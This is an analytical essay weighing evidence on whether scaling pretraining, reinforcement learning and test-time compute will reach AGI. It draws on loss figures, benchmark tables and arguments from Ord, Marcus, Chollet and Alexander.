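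- A rise of 6 points in a full year favours the skeptic by a factor of about 7.
- A second year like that, if its errors are independent of the first year's, brings the factor to about 50.

A drop to less than half the recent pace would be moderately strong evidence after a year and very strong evidence after two. That assumes companies keep enlarging their training runs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of training progress until they can monitor their models better. If they agree, the index could flatten because they held back training, not because scaling had reached a limit.

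### What OpenAI's loss figures add

Pachocki made that proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. It also reveals how well the company's pretrained models predict text they haven't seen. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to over 45%.

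Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) takes these figures as support for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. He's right about the loss, and skeptics who expected it to level off by now have to explain why it hasn't.

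But more computing power is unlikely to fully explain the sudden drop. Over a short stretch of the scaling curve, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by roughly the same small amount. If compute doubled every year before 2026, making the loss fall seven times as fast through compute alone would require compute to grow about 140-fold a year (2^7.1). Better methods or data probably caused much of the drop. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent automation.

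The measurement could also be misleading. Cotra and colleagues note that the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. Newer models may have trained on later code that resembles it, which would lower the loss without making them better at anything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measures it.

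The slow years before 2026 are more informative about the dispute. Mowshowitz points out that the pretrained models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, but GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher on the ECI. Most of the progress between them must have come from later training and test-time computation, which the broad version would predict but the narrow version wouldn't.

Pachocki sees later training as a way to "elicit" abilities that pretraining has already created. Patel's Skeptic made much the same point in 2023 as an objection. Although they agree about what reinforcement learning does, they disagree about how much a pretrained model already contains. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this by letting models attempt the same mathematics problems many times. With enough attempts, the pretrained models solved at least as many problems as the versions with reinforcement learning.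 The study used fairly small open models, but it suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly made them better at finding solutions they could already produce.

Pachocki also predicts that further abilities will emerge at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. A prediction that something new will appear rules out very little. He could strengthen the prediction by choosing a test that current models fail and naming the loss at which a model will pass it.

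### Separating scale from better methods

GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), although Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning and let the model reason for longer. A better model therefore doesn't always need a bigger training run. But the broad version of the scaling view includes scaling up reinforcement learning and reasoning time, so this isn't evidence against it.

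Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In 2023, Patel's Skeptic pointed out that Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated five times as much compute as GPT-4 but did about equally well on standard benchmarks. The Believer replied that Google hadn't caught up with OpenAI's algorithms. That may have been true, but an advocate who blames algorithms for a disappointing result can't then credit scale alone when a larger model with better algorithms succeeds.

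Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to sixfold a year. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, the combined effect is equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in compute accounts for about 60% of that effect and better algorithms account for the rest.

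The gains from scaling and from better algorithms are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the efficiency gains they could explain came from switching to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with compute, so the switch would have achieved much less without scaling.

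To isolate the effect of scale, researchers need to train models of different sizes in the same way. Meta's Llama families come close to this. The table uses Epoch's ECI scores and rough compute estimates based on the model sizes and amounts of training text that Meta reported.

| Family | Smallest and largest model (billions of parameters) | Increase in compute | ECI | Gain per tenfold increase |
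|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7 and 65 | 14 times | 96.0 to 109.7 | 12 points |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 70 | 10 times | 98.4 to 113.6 | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 405 | 50 times | 115.4 to 129.0 | 8 points |

Scale clearly helped in every family without any new ideas. The smaller gain in the third family might be a sign of diminishing returns, but this is weak evidence because the margin of error for its smallest model runs from 104 to 121.

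These results don't settle whether scale improves generalisation, because a larger model that only stored more facts and methods would also score higher on most benchmarks. A company could test this by giving models of several sizes the same reinforcement learning and the same harness, then testing them on secret games like those in ARC-AGI-3. If the scores barely rose with size, scale would be adding little to the ability skeptics care about.

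### The cost of scaling reinforcement learning

Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the broad version relies on reinforcement learning, which will soon become too expensive to scale. He starts from OpenAI's published charts for o1, in which a hundredfold increase in test-time computation raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning would therefore have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from test-time computation.

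Ord combines this with estimates that a thousandfold increase in test-time computation improves performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining computation, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. A similar step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning computation.

The first large increase in reinforcement learning was cheap because companies started by spending so little on it. If pretraining costs $100 million and reinforcement learning costs $100, a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning only doubles the total, to $200 million. A second millionfold increase would cost $100 trillion.

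Ord explains why the rapid gains of the first reasoning models may not continue, but he relied on charts for one model and one kind of test, and better training methods could change the rate of improvement. Progress hadn't slowed by June 2026. The best ECI score rose from 150.3 to 162.5 in the eight months after he published. But OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling quickly during part of that time, so the progress may have come from better pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. To test Ord's argument directly, a company would have to publish how much further reinforcement learning improves a fixed pretrained model.

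### Whose theory did recent success confirm?

Chollet saw adaptation during a test as "everything", while believers in scale saw it as a simple addition to a large model. Earlier results on ARC-AGI-1 allow a rough comparison.

| | Little or no adaptation during the test | Adaptation during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1–2% (Jack Cole's entry) | 35% (Jack Cole's entry) |
| Large model | 5% (GPT-4o) | 75.7% (o3) |

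Adaptation added about 33 points for the small model and 70 for the large ones. Size added only a few points without adaptation but 40 with it. These weren't controlled experiments. Cole had trained his model on millions of ARC-like puzzles, and it adapted by changing its weights, whereas o3 reasoned at length. Still, the pattern suggests that size and adaptation are each much more useful when combined, so both sides can cite it as support.

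Both sides made predictions. Chollet was right that larger models without adaptation would keep doing badly on ARC, but o3's best score came sooner than he expected. Patel's Believer correctly predicted in 2023 how much reinforcement learning would help. Patel himself complained that skeptics attributed GPT-4's success to a library of stored idioms only after the fact.

Marcus has claimed vindication more than once. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that those models improved partly by using symbolic tools such as code interpreters. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he also claimed vindication for Apple's study of the Tower of Hanoi. He read Astra's symbolic models of the ARC games the same way.

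The same essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, quotes the opposing view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". In that interview, Hinton added that this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs as well as a massive increase in scale. He was defending neural networks, not scale alone, so a new idea within deep learning wouldn't prove him wrong.

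If Marcus means that engineers must build symbolic machinery into an AI system, Astra counts against him, because it invented its own notation, and ARC Prize reported the runs with a code interpreter separately from the 99.9% result. If he means only that good reasoning uses explicit symbols, Astra supports him, but so do many systems that believers in scale would have predicted. This weaker claim doesn't contradict the broad version of the scaling view, which already includes tools and written reasoning.

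### Can the broad version absorb any new method?

The broad version can explain every success if its supporters may add any new method to the "present recipe" once it works. They can prevent this by fixing the recipe now: a transformer that companies pretrain to predict text, followed by reinforcement learning, with test-time computation and ordinary software tools. Larger amounts of these, and modest gains in efficiency, would count as scaling. Several other methods would not:

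- a network design that replaces the transformer and improves faster as it grows
- a system that updates its weights from experience while in use and keeps what it learns
- LeCun's proposal to predict abstract features of the world instead of words or pixels
- a symbolic reasoning engine that engineers build into the model

If AGI arrives through one of these methods, the broad version of the scaling view is wrong, even if the new system also needs enormous amounts of compute. Some cases will be hard to classify. For example, a model that makes a small lasting update to its weights every night might be using ordinary training on a new schedule. The two sides should agree on how to classify such cases before anyone knows whether the method works.

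### What Sutskever and Altman said

Marcus lists Sutskever and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the people who have lost faith in pure scaling. Their own statements are more limited. Transformer quotes Sutskever as saying that the new age of research comes "just with big computers", and he later clarified on X that scaling the present approach would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that something important would still be missing. So a rising index doesn't count against Sutskever, and a plateau would contradict part of what he said. He would be wrong if scaling supplied what he thinks is missing, the ability to generalise as well as people do.

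In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman as saying in March 2026, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". Altman expected it to be as big an improvement as the transformer was over earlier designs, but in the words Marcus quotes, he doesn't say that AGI requires it. Marcus contrasts the remark with Altman's January 2025 claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The two statements are compatible, since OpenAI could know one way to build AGI while Altman expects to find a better one. Altman also suggested using AI to help find the breakthrough, which is close to the indirect version of the scaling view.

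### If AGI needs a new idea

The writer Scott Alexander thinks the need for a new paradigm wouldn't delay AGI by much. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If the last comparable advance was a years ago, a common form of the rule is:

Chance of another within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

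The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years. He adds that companies already have the computing power to scale up a new idea quickly and would start trying alternatives within months if language models stopped improving.

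This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a missing idea puts AGI decades away. But the next big advance may not be the one AGI needs. If there is only an even chance that it is, the 25% falls to 12.5%. A rule based on the time since one past event is also a very rough guide.

Alexander expects progress to continue at about the same rate whether language models reach AGI or something replaces them. If he is right, a steady trend is equally likely with or without a new paradigm, so it can't be evidence that current methods are enough to reach AGI.

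Unlike his argument, the indirect version depends on who finds the new idea. Sarma and colleagues describe skeptics who think present systems can't invent the designs that would lead to AGI, because they can't reliably make the creative leaps this requires. Pachocki, by contrast, has said that simple ideas often go unnoticed for years and that AI could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". If AI does most of the research work at the leading companies by the end of 2028, but dated records show that people still came up with nearly all the important ideas, the indirect version will look much weaker.

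A rise in the share of research that AI does wouldn't be enough to confirm that scaling leads to AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that more automation may only keep progress at its current pace as advances become harder to find. Researchers would also need to measure the results, such as how quickly the compute required for a fixed level of performance falls.

### What a $10 billion training run could show

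Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence on the broad version to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. They would look for reliable performance on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning, problems of cause and effect, and long, multi-step tasks. If performance on these levelled off or remained brittle despite far more compute, they would take it as support for the view that present designs aren't enough. They don't think a lower loss or higher benchmark scores would settle the question, since both sides expect those. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design tests that separate real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation.

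Their proposal also needs a numerical forecast and a way to separate the effect of scale from other improvements. A company could supply both by first training smaller models with the same method. If a $100 million model solved 20% of a secret set of novel tasks and a $1 billion model solved 35%, an advocate might forecast 50% for a $10 billion model and publish that forecast before training begins. A score near 50% would be strong evidence that scale itself improves performance on such tasks. A score of 36% would be the kind of plateau that the broad version rules out, especially if the score barely rose again at $100 billion.
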